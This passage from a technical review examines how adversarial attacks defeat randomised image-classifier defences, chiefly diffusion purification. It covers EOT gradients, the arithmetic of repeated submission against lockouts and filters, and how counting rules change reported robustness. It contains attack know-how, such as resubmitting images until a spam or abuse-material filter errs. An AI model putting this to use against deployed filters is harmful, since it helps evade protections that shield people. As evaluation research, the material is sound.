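| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
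|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Image transformations by Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Detector by Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

On the fifth defence, the attack without EOT succeeded on 98.4% of images using 40,000 gradients, while an EOT attack succeeded on 100% using 100,000.

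Against random resizing and padding, an attack that used 200 gradients succeeded on every image, although it could sample at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns (1.6%). The patterns must therefore share most of their weak points.

An ordinary attack can average over the randomness because it makes a new draw at every step. If the steps are small, the image barely changes from one to the next, so the sum of many steps points in roughly the same direction as an average over many draws. Gao and colleagues call this an implicit expectation across iterations. Xie and colleagues' attack did much worse because it kept returning to the same few patterns.

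Stronger randomness made EOT worthwhile. Gao and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier output a particular wrong label when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added to its input. Using 1,000 gradients each, EOT with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while PGD with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%. With half as much noise, PGD without EOT did well if it ran for more steps.

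EOT still has a place in strong evaluations, as Gao and colleagues point out, but these experiments show that attacking a defence can require EOT only if the defence's random draws differ enough. Diffusion purification meets that condition far better than random resizing does.

### Is EOT a transfer attack?

In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a plain-language account of their work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues describe EOT as an attack on an ensemble of many configurations of the defence. Liu and Wei object that the defence classifies with a single draw, not with this ensemble, so even EOT is a transfer attack from the average system to one draw.

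One experiment with diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 compared, for each image, the direction found by EOT with the direction PGD found when the attacker knew the test draw. The mean correlation was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This is low, though about twice the 0.08 correlation between attacks on two different draws.

The accuracies follow the same order. PGD reduced accuracy to 71.9% when the randomness was left free during the attack, adding EOT reduced it to 59.3%, and attacking a known draw reduced it to 23.7%. EOT therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between ordinary PGD and the attack on a known draw.

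Liu and Wei conclude that most of the robustness reported for diffusion purification is gradient masking, meaning that the model looks robust only because the attacker's gradients are poor. The correlation alone doesn't establish this. An attacker who can't know the next random draw should target the average over draws, and even a perfect attack on that average would correlate imperfectly with the best attack on any one draw. A low correlation shows how much knowing the draw would help, but it doesn't separate the shortfall due to a poor estimate of the average from the shortfall due to not knowing the draw.

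### More draws and better gradients

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) blame the earlier attacks instead. They argue that ordinary gradient attacks defeat diffusion purification if the gradients are accurate and the attacker averages over enough random draws. Such an attack, they argue, acts on the diffusion model itself, changing the distribution of purified images so that the classifier mislabels more of them.

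Earlier attacks on purification typically averaged 10 to 20 draws. Kassis and colleagues wrote software that processes the draws in parallel, which allowed up to 128 on CIFAR-10. To see how many were necessary, they took one image, computed the averaged gradient 20 times for each number of draws and measured the spread of the 20 results. The spread fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 draws. This roughly fits the $1/n$ rule, since increasing the draws from 10 to 64 cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 2.5, and doubling them to 128 cuts it by only a further factor of 1.4.

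Kassis and colleagues also found errors in the gradients. Backpropagating through a hundred denoising steps takes too much memory, so programs store only the intermediate images and recompute the rest on the way back. In some setups, rounding made the time steps on the way back differ slightly from those on the way forward. In a test on one image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient at the usual purification strength of $t^* = 0.1$. An attacker can't remove this error by averaging, because it affects every draw.

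With corrected gradients, accuracy on a single test draw fell from the 62.11% in earlier work to 48.05%. This supports their complaint about faulty gradients but is little evidence about the effect of using 128 draws. Their main comparisons of attacks on CIFAR-10 within the usual pixel limit of 8/255 used only 10 draws per step. They used 128 for a separate attack that makes smooth changes across many pixels, but that attack has a perceptual limit instead of a pixel limit, so it doesn't show what more draws would do at 8/255.

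Faulty gradients are also unlikely to explain Liu and Wei's low correlation. Their attack with a known draw reduced accuracy to 23.7%, which would be hard to do with badly wrong gradients. The two groups measured different kinds of agreement. Kassis and colleagues' curve measures agreement between repeated estimates of the average gradient, while Liu and Wei's correlation measures agreement between an averaged attack and the best attack on one draw. The first can become nearly perfect while the second stays low.

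The cosine approximation gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. If attacker and defender each use one draw, the cosine is $1/(1+R)$, and with unlimited attack draws it rises to the square root of that. A single-draw correlation of 0.08 would therefore put the ceiling at about 0.29. But the approximation describes one gradient step from the original image. An attack that takes many steps might reach a region where the gradients of different draws agree better, and it should do so if Kassis and colleagues are right that attacks can steer the purifier. The estimated ceiling would then be too low.

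An experiment could settle much of this by running EOT against one purifier with verified gradients, raising the number of draws per step from 10 to 64, 128 and beyond, and continuing each attack until the average loss stopped rising. It would then test every perturbation on many fresh draws and compare the results with an attack that used the same code but knew the draw. If accuracy on fresh draws kept falling towards the known-draw figure as the number of draws per step rose, poor gradient estimates would explain most of the apparent robustness. If it levelled off well above that figure, and restarting the search didn't help, the remaining gap would come from the attacker not knowing the next draw, which averaging cannot remove.

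The existing figures are not enough to settle this. The 48.05% is still about twice Liu and Wei's 23.7%, but it comes from a different implementation and an attack of only ten steps. Liu and Wei report no attacks with a correlation between 0.2 and 1, and they expect that any attack in that range, possibly EOT with many more draws, would reduce accuracy further.

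## How variance across draws becomes attack success under repeated submission

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has less need to predict the next random draw, because they can keep submitting the image until the defence misclassifies it.

### What a retry adds

Take one altered image with failure probability $q$, and suppose that the draws are independent. The defence classifies the image correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^N$, so the attacker gets at least one wrong answer with probability

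$$S_N(q) = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

A single submission succeeds with probability $q$. A retry helps only if the first submission fails and the second succeeds, so it adds

$$S_2(q) - S_1(q) = (1-q)\,q$$

The attacker's gain from one retry equals the within-input variance. The failure indicator is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so it equals its own square, and its variance is $q - q^2$. The gain is largest at $q = 0.5$, where one retry raises the attacker's chance from 50% to 75%. For a deterministic classifier, the gain is zero because $q$ is either 0 or 1.

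If each submission independently has probability $q$ of getting a wrong answer, the attacker needs $1/q$ submissions on average to get the first one. At $q = 0.1$, the average is 10 submissions, and a 95% chance of success takes 29. At $q = 0.001$, the average is 1,000, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

Repeated submission also makes mediocre perturbations useful to an attacker. An image that fools the defence on 30% of draws will usually fail if the attacker has one try, but over ten tries with independent draws it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

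### How failures are spread over inputs

A test set contains many images, each with its own $q$. Let $\bar q$ be their average, which is the failure rate that an ordinary test with one draw per image estimates. If both the image and the draw are random, the variance of failure splits into two parts:

$$\bar q(1 - \bar q) = \mathrm{Var}_x\left[q(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[q(x)\left(1 - q(x)\right)\right]$$

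The total variance is the sum of the variance between inputs and the average variance within each input. The variance between inputs is large when some images nearly always fail and others almost never do. The average within-input variance equals the average gain from one retry. Because the total depends only on the average failure rate $\bar q$, more variance between inputs at a given $\bar q$ means less gain from retrying.

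Three imaginary defences, each with an average failure rate of 10%, show how much the split matters.

| How the defence fails | Variance between inputs | Variance within inputs | Success in 1 try | Success in 2 tries | Success in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of inputs always fail | 0.09 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A fifth of inputs fail half the time | 0.04 | 0.05 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
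| Every input fails a tenth of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 10% | 19% | 65% |

The last row is the worst possible case for the defender at this average. For $N$ of 2 or more, the second derivative of $S_N(q)$ is $-N(N-1)(1-q)^{N-2}$, which is never positive, so the curve is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[S_N(q(x))\right] \le S_N(\bar q)$$

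The two sides are equal when every input has the same $q$. The first row is the best case because $S_N(q)$ is at least $q$, with equality only when $q$ is 0 or 1.

Within-input variance determines the gain from the first retry but not from later ones. Suppose that five ninths of inputs fail a tenth of the time, another 4.4% always fail and the rest never do. The average failure rate is again 10% and the within-input variance is 0.05, as in the middle row. Two tries again give an attack success rate of 15%, but ten tries give 41% instead of 20%. Rare failures across many inputs take more tries to exploit, so retries keep adding successes after they would have stopped helping against frequent failures on a few inputs.

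A test with one draw per image would measure 90% accuracy for all of these defences. With two draws per image, an evaluator can estimate how much an attacker gains from one retry, because that gain is half the share of images classified correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the other.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on attacks against diffusion purification, proves that an unbiased estimate of an image's chance of surviving $M$ tries requires testing the image on at least $M$ draws. This is because $(1-q)^M$ is a polynomial of degree $M$ in $q$, while the expected value of anything calculated from $n$ draws is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. With fewer than $M$ draws, the obvious method of substituting the observed failure rate for $q$ makes the defence look more robust than it is, on average.

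Figures from the same paper show where a real defence lies between the two extremes. Wang, Fu and colleagues ran DiffPure ten times on each image, including unaltered images. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the average failure rate, assuming every image has the same $q$.

| Unaltered images | Average failure on one draw | Wrong at least once in ten draws | Expected if all images had the same $q$ |
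|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 3.0% | 4.7% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 23.4% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 46.8% | 73.5% | 99.8% |

On all three datasets, failures are concentrated on particular images much more than if they were spread evenly. Even so, ten draws raised the failure rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.6 times its single-draw value without any attack. Someone who wants a wrong label for an ordinary photograph can therefore sometimes get one by resubmitting it.

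Under attack at $\epsilon = 8/255$, DiffPure gave both right and wrong answers across ten draws for 46.3% of CIFAR-10 images. For two other purifiers, the share was at least 32.6%. These shares probably understate how many images have a per-draw failure probability $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, because an image with $q = 0.01$ shows no failure in ten draws about 90% of the time.

Robustness tests can also resubmit images by accident. Each attack an evaluator runs on the same image gives the defence another chance to fail, even if the attack has no effect. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which proposes a randomised classifier that can refuse to answer, notes that even a clean image will probably be rejected at least once over enough repeated tests. Its tests therefore use a fixed set of noise vectors whenever several attacks target the same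 image.

### The Nag Factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses this arithmetic to argue against randomised defences. It calls the effect the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker submits the same input repeatedly and needs to see only the predicted label.

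The argument depends on three premises:

- One wrong answer is enough for the attacker.
- Each submission gets a fresh draw, independent of the earlier ones.
- Retries are cheap and carry little risk.

If all three conditions hold, each retry raises the attacker's chance of success on any image with $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. A deterministic version of the defence returns the same answer every time, so retrying doesn't help. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the randomised version is always more vulnerable to such an attacker.

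To support this, they write that the randomised defence's probability of surviving $N$ tries, $(1-q)^N$ in the notation used here, can't exceed the accuracy of the same defence with its random numbers fixed. That is true on average over the choice of fixed seed, but not for each input.

If each random draw misclassifies an image with probability $q = 0.1$, the randomised defence classifies it correctly on all ten tries with probability 0.35. A fixed-seed version is right on every try for 90% of seeds and wrong on every try for the other 10%. Its accuracy averaged over seeds is $1 - q = 0.9$, so the inequality $(1-q)^N \le 1-q$ holds. With one of the unlucky seeds, however, its accuracy on this image is 0, which is below 0.35, and the inequality is reversed. Fixing the seed therefore replaces a 65% chance of at least one error in ten tries with a 10% chance of an error that the attacker can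 repeat on every try.

Over a large test set, accuracy with one fixed seed should usually be close to the average across seeds, because lucky and unlucky results on individual images mostly cancel out. It could still be noticeably lower if a single noise pattern happened to be bad for many images at once.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, classified every copy, shuffled the results and divided them into groups of size $n$. The most frequent label in a group counted as one prediction of the smoothed classifier. With $n = 100$, this gave 1,000 predictions per image. They raised the share of correct predictions for each image to the power $N$ and averaged the results over the images to estimate the accuracy against an attacker with $N$ tries.

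For comparison, they fixed the random seed so that every prediction used the same noise patterns. This version needed only one prediction per image for each $n$. Its accuracy stayed flat as the number of tries grew, while the randomised version's fell below it at every group size they compared, including $n = 100$, the setting they took from Cohen and colleagues.

The experiment shows that predictions for the same input still vary enough after a vote over 100 copies for retries to matter. The calculation assumes that a deployed system's draws are independent, which the experiment doesn't test. Lucas and colleagues describe no adversarial perturbation here, so the accuracies reflect errors that the noise alone causes on ordinary test images. An image that an attacker has pushed towards the decision boundary would typically have a higher $q$, so retries would succeed sooner.

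### Lockouts and services without memory

Many login systems limit the number of attempts. Apple devices require a passcode or password after five failed biometric matches, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*. Wang, Fu and colleagues also give the example of a laboratory whose face-recognition lock allows five attempts.

NIST, the US standards institute, sets looser upper limits in its digital identity guidelines. A biometric system may allow five consecutive failures, or ten if it can detect fakes such as a photograph held up to the camera. After that it must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. At 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with fake detection, it must turn off biometric login.

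These limits help little against an image with a high failure probability. At $q = 0.1$, an attacker succeeds within five tries 41% of the time, within ten 65% and within fifty 99.5%. Under NIST's rules for systems without fake detection, the 45 delayed attempts would take less than 23 minutes at the minimum delay. However, the attacker would also need a physical device that the user holds, because NIST permits biometrics only together with one.

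The same limits work well when the chance of success per attempt is tiny. NIST requires biometric systems to accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons, as measured with impostors who make no special effort. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty at that rate would be about 0.5%. An adversarial example is a deliberate attack, so its $q$ can't be inferred from that rate.

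Biometric errors also show how failures can be concentrated on particular inputs. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock a device with Face ID at less than one in a million, but says the chance is higher for twins and for siblings who look like the user. A twin who reliably matches succeeds on the first try, so a five-try limit can't keep them out. A stranger with an independent one-in-a-million chance on each try has only about a one-in-200,000 chance over five tries.

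A limit on consecutive failures doesn't necessarily cap the total number of tries. NIST advises systems to disregard earlier failures once the legitimate user has logged in, so an attacker could stop short of the limit, wait for the user to log in and start again. Lucas and colleagues also consider a group of attackers who share the work, which weakens any per-sender limit.

Some services keep no record of previous attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit. Kassis and colleagues give spam filters, phishing filters and detectors of child sexual abuse material as examples. They argue that a test with ten draws, which suits a login system with a lockout, is too lenient for such services. If each copy of a spammer's message has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, sending 100 copies gives a 63% chance that at least one arrives, and sending 500 gives a 99% chance.

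Kassis and colleagues also state that any stochastic defence fails given enough queries. That holds for every input with $q$ above zero, but not for an input on which the defence is right for every possible draw. The number of queries needed grows as $1/q$. At one failure in a million draws, the attacker needs a million submissions on average, which may be more than the success is worth.

### Correlated draws

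The formula for $N$ tries assumes that each submission gets an independent draw. If two draws fail with correlation $\rho$, the gain from one retry becomes

$$S_2 - S_1 = (1 - \rho)\,q(1-q)$$

At $\rho = 0$ this reduces to the earlier result. At $\rho = 1$ the second answer always repeats the first, so retrying does not raise the attacker's chance of success, even though the defence may still look random to someone who submits different images.

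A defender can get $\rho = 1$ by deriving the random numbers from the input. *ADS-C* (2026) uses this approach against a different attack, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. The defence slightly changes those answers, and if it drew new random numbers for each query, an attacker could repeat the query and average out the changes. *ADS-C* instead computes most of the change from the input and draws the remaining random choice once per input from a fixed seed, so repeated queries return identical answers. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong answer once will always get it.

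Draws can also be negatively correlated, which helps the attacker at first. Suppose a defence cycles through ten seeds in order, and an image fails on exactly one of them. Its failure probability is 0.1, but an attacker who submits it ten times is certain to succeed, compared with a 65% chance under independent draws. If the image fails on none of the ten seeds, retrying never works. For an image that fails on a tenth of all possible seeds, ten randomly chosen seeds include at least one bad one about 65% of the time. Averaged over the choice of seeds, the defence therefore does no worse in ten tries than one with independent draws, and further tries don't help the attacker.

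Repeated submission can also reveal the randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that misleads attackers who use changes in the model's scores to find adversarial examples. The paper considers a version that picks one of two outputs at random, but rejects it because an attacker could repeat a query until both had appeared. It puts the expected number of queries at five for two equally likely outputs. With independent draws the correct number is three, because the first query reveals one output and the other takes two more queries on average.

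### When one success isn't enough, and when failure is costly

Some attacks succeed only if the defence is wrong $k$ times in a row, which happens with probability $q^k$. Randomness helps the defender in this case, because an image with $q = 0.5$ gets three wrong answers in a row only 12.5% of the time, whereas an image that fools a deterministic classifier does so every time. Athalye and colleagues applied this stricter standard by requiring all ten draws to be wrong.

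A single bad draw also matters less if the system bases its answer on many draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, treat a purification defence as an approximation to one classifier that averages over all possible draws. They warn that counting an attack as successful at the first broken draw can exaggerate its effect. DiffPure's results support this warning, since 23.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images would count as broken in ten draws. But for an attacker who needs only one wrong answer, it makes no difference whether the perturbation or the noise caused it.

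Each submission may also have a cost $c$. If a success is worth $V$, an attacker who knows $q$ and submits until one attempt succeeds expects to spend $c/q$ in total, so the attack is profitable on average when $qV > c$. Because the draws are independent, a failure doesn't change $q$ or the decision whether to continue.

An attacker who doesn't know $q$ learns something about it from each failed attempt. After one failed attempt on a random input, the chance that the next succeeds is the average within-input variance divided by $1 - \bar q$. For the imaginary defences with an average failure rate of 10%, this chance is still 10% if the defence fails a tenth of the time on every input, 5.6% if it fails half the time on a fifth of inputs, and zero if it always fails on a tenth of inputs. In the last two cases, the attacker should switch to another input. White-box attackers can avoid many of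 these wasted attempts, because they can estimate $q$ on a private copy and submit only their most promising image.

The risk of detection can limit an attack more effectively than its cost. Suppose that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability $d$ and blocks the attacker for good on noticing one. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

$$\frac{q}{q + d(1-q)}$$

however many tries the system would otherwise allow. At $q = 0.1$, detecting a tenth of failures reduces this chance from near certainty to 53%, and detecting half of them reduces it to 18%. If the defender notices every failure, the chance falls to $q$, the same as for a single submission.

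## How to measure robustness when the answer is random

An attacker who gets ten tries at a randomised defence will break it more often than an attacker who gets one. A test therefore has to specify how many random draws count and how to combine their results. Published CIFAR-10 robustness scores for DiffPure, the diffusion purifier by Nie and colleagues, range from 10% to 81% at the same perturbation limit, partly because some attacks are much stronger than others and partly because researchers count draws differently.

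### Four counting rules

Suppose a test has $S$ altered images and classifies each on $N$ draws. Let $A_{ji}$ be 1 if the defence gets image $j$ wrong on draw $i$, and 0 if it gets it right. The common rules are

$$R_{\text{one}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} A_{j1} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{average}} = 1 - \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} A_{ji}$$

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} \max_i A_{ji} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{majority}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_j \neq y_j\right]$$

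where $y_j$ is the correct label and $\hat y_j$ is the label that the defence returns most often over the $N$ draws.

The table shows an invented defence on five images and ten draws, where ✗ marks a wrong answer.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Wrong draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 |
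| C | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 4 |
| E | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 9 |

The first draw alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, because the defence gets C and E wrong. The average over all 50 answers is 66%. Worst of ten gives 20%, because only A is correct on all ten draws. If E's wrong answers mostly agree on one label, majority of ten gives 80%, because the defence gets only E wrong.

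A single draw and the average over draws both estimate $1 - \bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the mean failure probability. The average is less noisy. In the table, a test that used a single column could have reported anything from 40% to 100%. The worst-of-$N$ score estimates the mean of $(1-q)^N$, which keeps falling as $N$ grows unless every $q$ is 0 or 1, so worst-of-ten and worst-of-twenty scores are not comparable. With many draws, the majority score approaches the share of images for which the correct label is the most likely.

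For a whole test set, one draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of how often a one-try attacker fails, but it can't measure the effect of retries. Kassis and colleagues call this one-draw test statistically invalid because one draw can't reveal an image's failure probability, but that objection holds only for a single image. They also object that a few fragile images can dominate the average, but one image can move it by at most $1/S$, no more than under the other rules. A better objection is that the average hides how failures are spread over images.

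Unlike the other rules, the majority rule evaluates a modified version of the defence. DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues designed it, purifies each image once, so a majority-of-ten score applies to a version that purifies each image ten times. The rule also needs a convention for ties. Kassis and colleagues count an attack as successful only if more than half of the draws are wrong, so a five–five split counts as a failed attack.

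### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2025

All figures here are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% in the test described earlier, and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) quotes 71.29% from the same work, probably for a larger classifier. Both are one-draw scores. To save memory, Nie and colleagues computed the attacker's gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards through the purifier instead of storing every intermediate image. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

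Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". The attacker approximates the purifier with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, which makes the chain short enough to differentiate directly. They ran PGD with EOT five times on a fixed set of 512 images, using 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

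None of that 27.5-point fall comes from the counting rule, since both are one-draw scores. But the size of the fall depended on the attack as well as the gradients. DiffPure still scored 63.60% when Lee and Kim gave surrogate gradients to AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that Nie and colleagues had also used. So better gradients lowered DiffPure's score by perhaps 7 points under AutoAttack and by over 27 under PGD with EOT.

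Li and colleagues then computed the full gradient and got 45.83% over three runs on 512 images. Doubling the draws per step gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the spread between runs, so the attack had apparently reached its limit. The 45.83% is again a one-draw score, as is the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues got with corrected gradients in only ten steps. Three groups that computed the gradient in different ways therefore got scores within about two points of one another.

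In DiffHammer, Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that a single evaluation "underestimates resubmit risks" and switched to counting the worst of ten. They also changed the attack to concentrate on the draws that look vulnerable, because they think averaging gradients over all draws mixes useful directions with misleading ones. According to their abstract, the attack needs only 10 to 30 steps.

In the figures that Kassis and colleagues reproduce, DiffPure's robust accuracy under worst of ten was 22.66% against DiffHammer and 36.91% against ordinary PGD, so about 14 points of the fall are due to the new attack. The 9 points between 36.91% and Li and colleagues' 45.83% are a rough estimate of the counting rule's contribution. The true contribution is probably larger, because the PGD attack in that comparison had poor gradients. The code purified images in fine steps but computed gradients as if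 the steps were coarse.

When Kassis and colleagues repaired this fault and reran DiffHammer with correct gradients under the same rule, the score fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. For DiffAttack, an older method that adds a loss at every denoising step, it fell from 33.79% to 15.63%. Correcting the gradients alone therefore lowered the scores by 12 to 18 points.

Their main result uses AutoAttack with full gradients on 256 images, for up to 100 steps. DiffPure scored 17.19% under worst of ten and 39.45% under majority of ten. The classifier, attack and gradients are the same in both cases, so the 22-point gap comes from the counting rule. The gap is 57 images on which the attack succeeded in at least one of the ten draws but not in most of them.

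The fall from their own one-draw 48.05% to 17.19% is harder to divide among its causes. Between those two tests they changed the rule, but they also switched to a larger classifier, ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 10, and used 10 draws per gradient instead of 128.

A closer comparison uses the rule that Liu and colleagues proposed: purify the final altered image 20 times and count it as a failure if any result is misclassified. Their own attack left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of about 56%. Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and got 30.86%, so at least 25 points of the 56% reflected a weak attack. Robust accuracy with one draw on the same classifier was 48.05%, about 17 points higher than with 20. Most of that difference comes from the counting rule, though the 20-draw attack also took 20 steps instead of 10.

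| Test | Gradient | Counting rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One draw | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Full | One draw | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected | One draw | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected | Any of 20 draws of the final image | 30.86% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | Faulty surrogate | Worst of ten, at every step | 22.66% |
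| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected | Worst of ten, at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

### Ten draws, a hundred times over

In the table, "at every step" means that the evaluator in the worst-of-ten tests purifies the current image ten times after each step of the attack and stops as soon as one answer is wrong. Over 100 steps, an image can face up to 1,000 draws. If the attack had no effect and the image had a 1% chance of failure on every draw, ten draws would catch a failure about 10% of the time, while 1,000 draws would almost always catch one.

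BPDA, a very weak attack on DiffPure, shows the effect in real data. The attacker computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. Under the one-draw rule, Lee and Kim measured 81.45% robust accuracy and Li and colleagues 81.40%, against about 90% on clean images. Kassis and colleagues found 72.27% under majority of ten but 32.81% under worst of ten. The set-ups differ in detail, but a gap that wide must come mostly from the counting rule. Under worst of ten, DiffPure fails on two thirds of the images because the noise has many chances to cause an error by itself.

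For the same reason, a worst-of-ten score belongs beside a clean accuracy that is also measured under worst of ten. Kassis and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 89.06%, which looks like a one-draw figure because it is close to the roughly 90% that other groups measured with one draw.

The stricter test suits an attacker who can send a service a thousand slightly different images, but it is too strict for one facing a lock that allows ten attempts. The second attacker gains nothing from fooling a private copy unless the chosen image also fools the live system on its own random draws. If that image has a $q$ of 0.05, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, yet the stopping rule would almost certainly record it as broken. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by letting the attack finish, saving one image and scoring it on fresh draws, as Liu and colleagues' rule does.

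### The guided variant and ImageNet

Another purifier, GDMP, guides the denoising by pulling the image towards the input at each step, which preserves more of the original content. On CIFAR-10 it purifies each image four times in a row. Its first reported scores were as good as DiffPure's, but they came from attacks that ignored or approximated the purifier. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with surrogate gradients. None of this drop of over 51 points comes from how the results were counted.

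Guidance also gives the attacker an extra route, because the input affects the output at every denoising step, not just the first. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier code left this route out of the gradient. When they included it, GDMP scored 19.53% on one draw, 10.55% when a failure on any of 20 draws of the final image counted as a break, 7.03% under worst of ten at every step and 16.8% under majority of ten. The gap between worst of ten and majority of ten is about 10 points, less than half of DiffPure's, so when the attack succeeds against GDMP, it tends to succeed on most draws.

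MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker who ignores the guidance has no gradient to follow. Its published score was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in their attack, the score was 2.73% under worst of 128 and 25.78% under majority of 128. The majority vote is much more lenient, so most of the 67-point gap between 92.67% and 25.78% must come from the gradients missing in the original evaluation.

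On ImageNet, they used a limit of 4/255 and eight draws, which makes the worst-case rule slightly milder than on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier and classifier | Worst of eight | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 20.70% | 32.83% |

On ImageNet, GDMP is no weaker than DiffPure. The ImageNet version purifies once instead of four times and uses a different measure of similarity to the input, so GDMP's poor result on CIFAR-10 may be due more to its settings there than to guidance in general.

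### Stable averages, unstable predictions

Many papers repeat a test under several seeds and report how little the accuracy moved. For a randomised defence this is weak evidence of stability. Take 10,000 images that each fail independently on 30% of draws. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046$$

or 0.46 percentage points, so two runs might give 70.2% and 69.8%. But an image changes between right and wrong from one run to the next with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. About 4,200 images change, half in each direction, and the changes cancel in the total.

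The same calculation works in reverse. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs on $S$ fixed images. If the draws are independent across images, then $s^2$ is the average within-input variance divided by $S$, and the share of images that change between two runs is twice that variance:

$$\text{share that change} = 2 S s^2$$

Lee and Kim reported a standard deviation of 1.44 points over five runs with 512 images, which implies that the outcome changed for about 21% of images between runs. The 21% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because five runs are too few to estimate the variance precisely and a repeated attack also finds a somewhat different perturbation each time.

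Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) report a table of this kind in *T-VSS*, which defends CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to short text descriptions. For each picture, the defence makes 63 randomly cropped, flipped and distorted copies, finds the main directions in which their features differ from the original's, and shifts all the features along those directions until the predictions become more confident. Over three runs with different random seeds on eight datasets, the standard deviation of mean robust accuracy was 0.1 points for three versions of CLIP and 0.2 for the fourth. The paper concludes that the method is not sensitive to the random copies generated at test time.

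The table supports that conclusion for the average but can't establish it for individual pictures. A rerun should give a similar average, and the gains of 2 to 3 points over the best earlier defence on three of these versions are not due to lucky runs. But the eight test sets hold 33,546 pictures in total, and if each picture failed independently 30% of the time, the mean over the datasets would still vary by only 0.29 points. Taken at face value, a spread of 0.1 points corresponds to about 5% of pictures changing between runs, and 0.2 points to about 21%.

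Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Reporting how many images the model answered differently in two of the runs would have resolved this uncertainty, and the data for that count already existed.

A small spread across seeds also doesn't show that the attack was strong. The three-seed test used adversarial examples made against plain CLIP by an attacker unaware of the defence. Jang and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the defence and differentiates through its random views. Under this attack, one version of CLIP's robust accuracy on pictures of flowers fell from 50.6% to 4.0%. Too weak an attack can therefore overstate robust accuracy by about 47 points under every seed.

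### Sampling error and what to report

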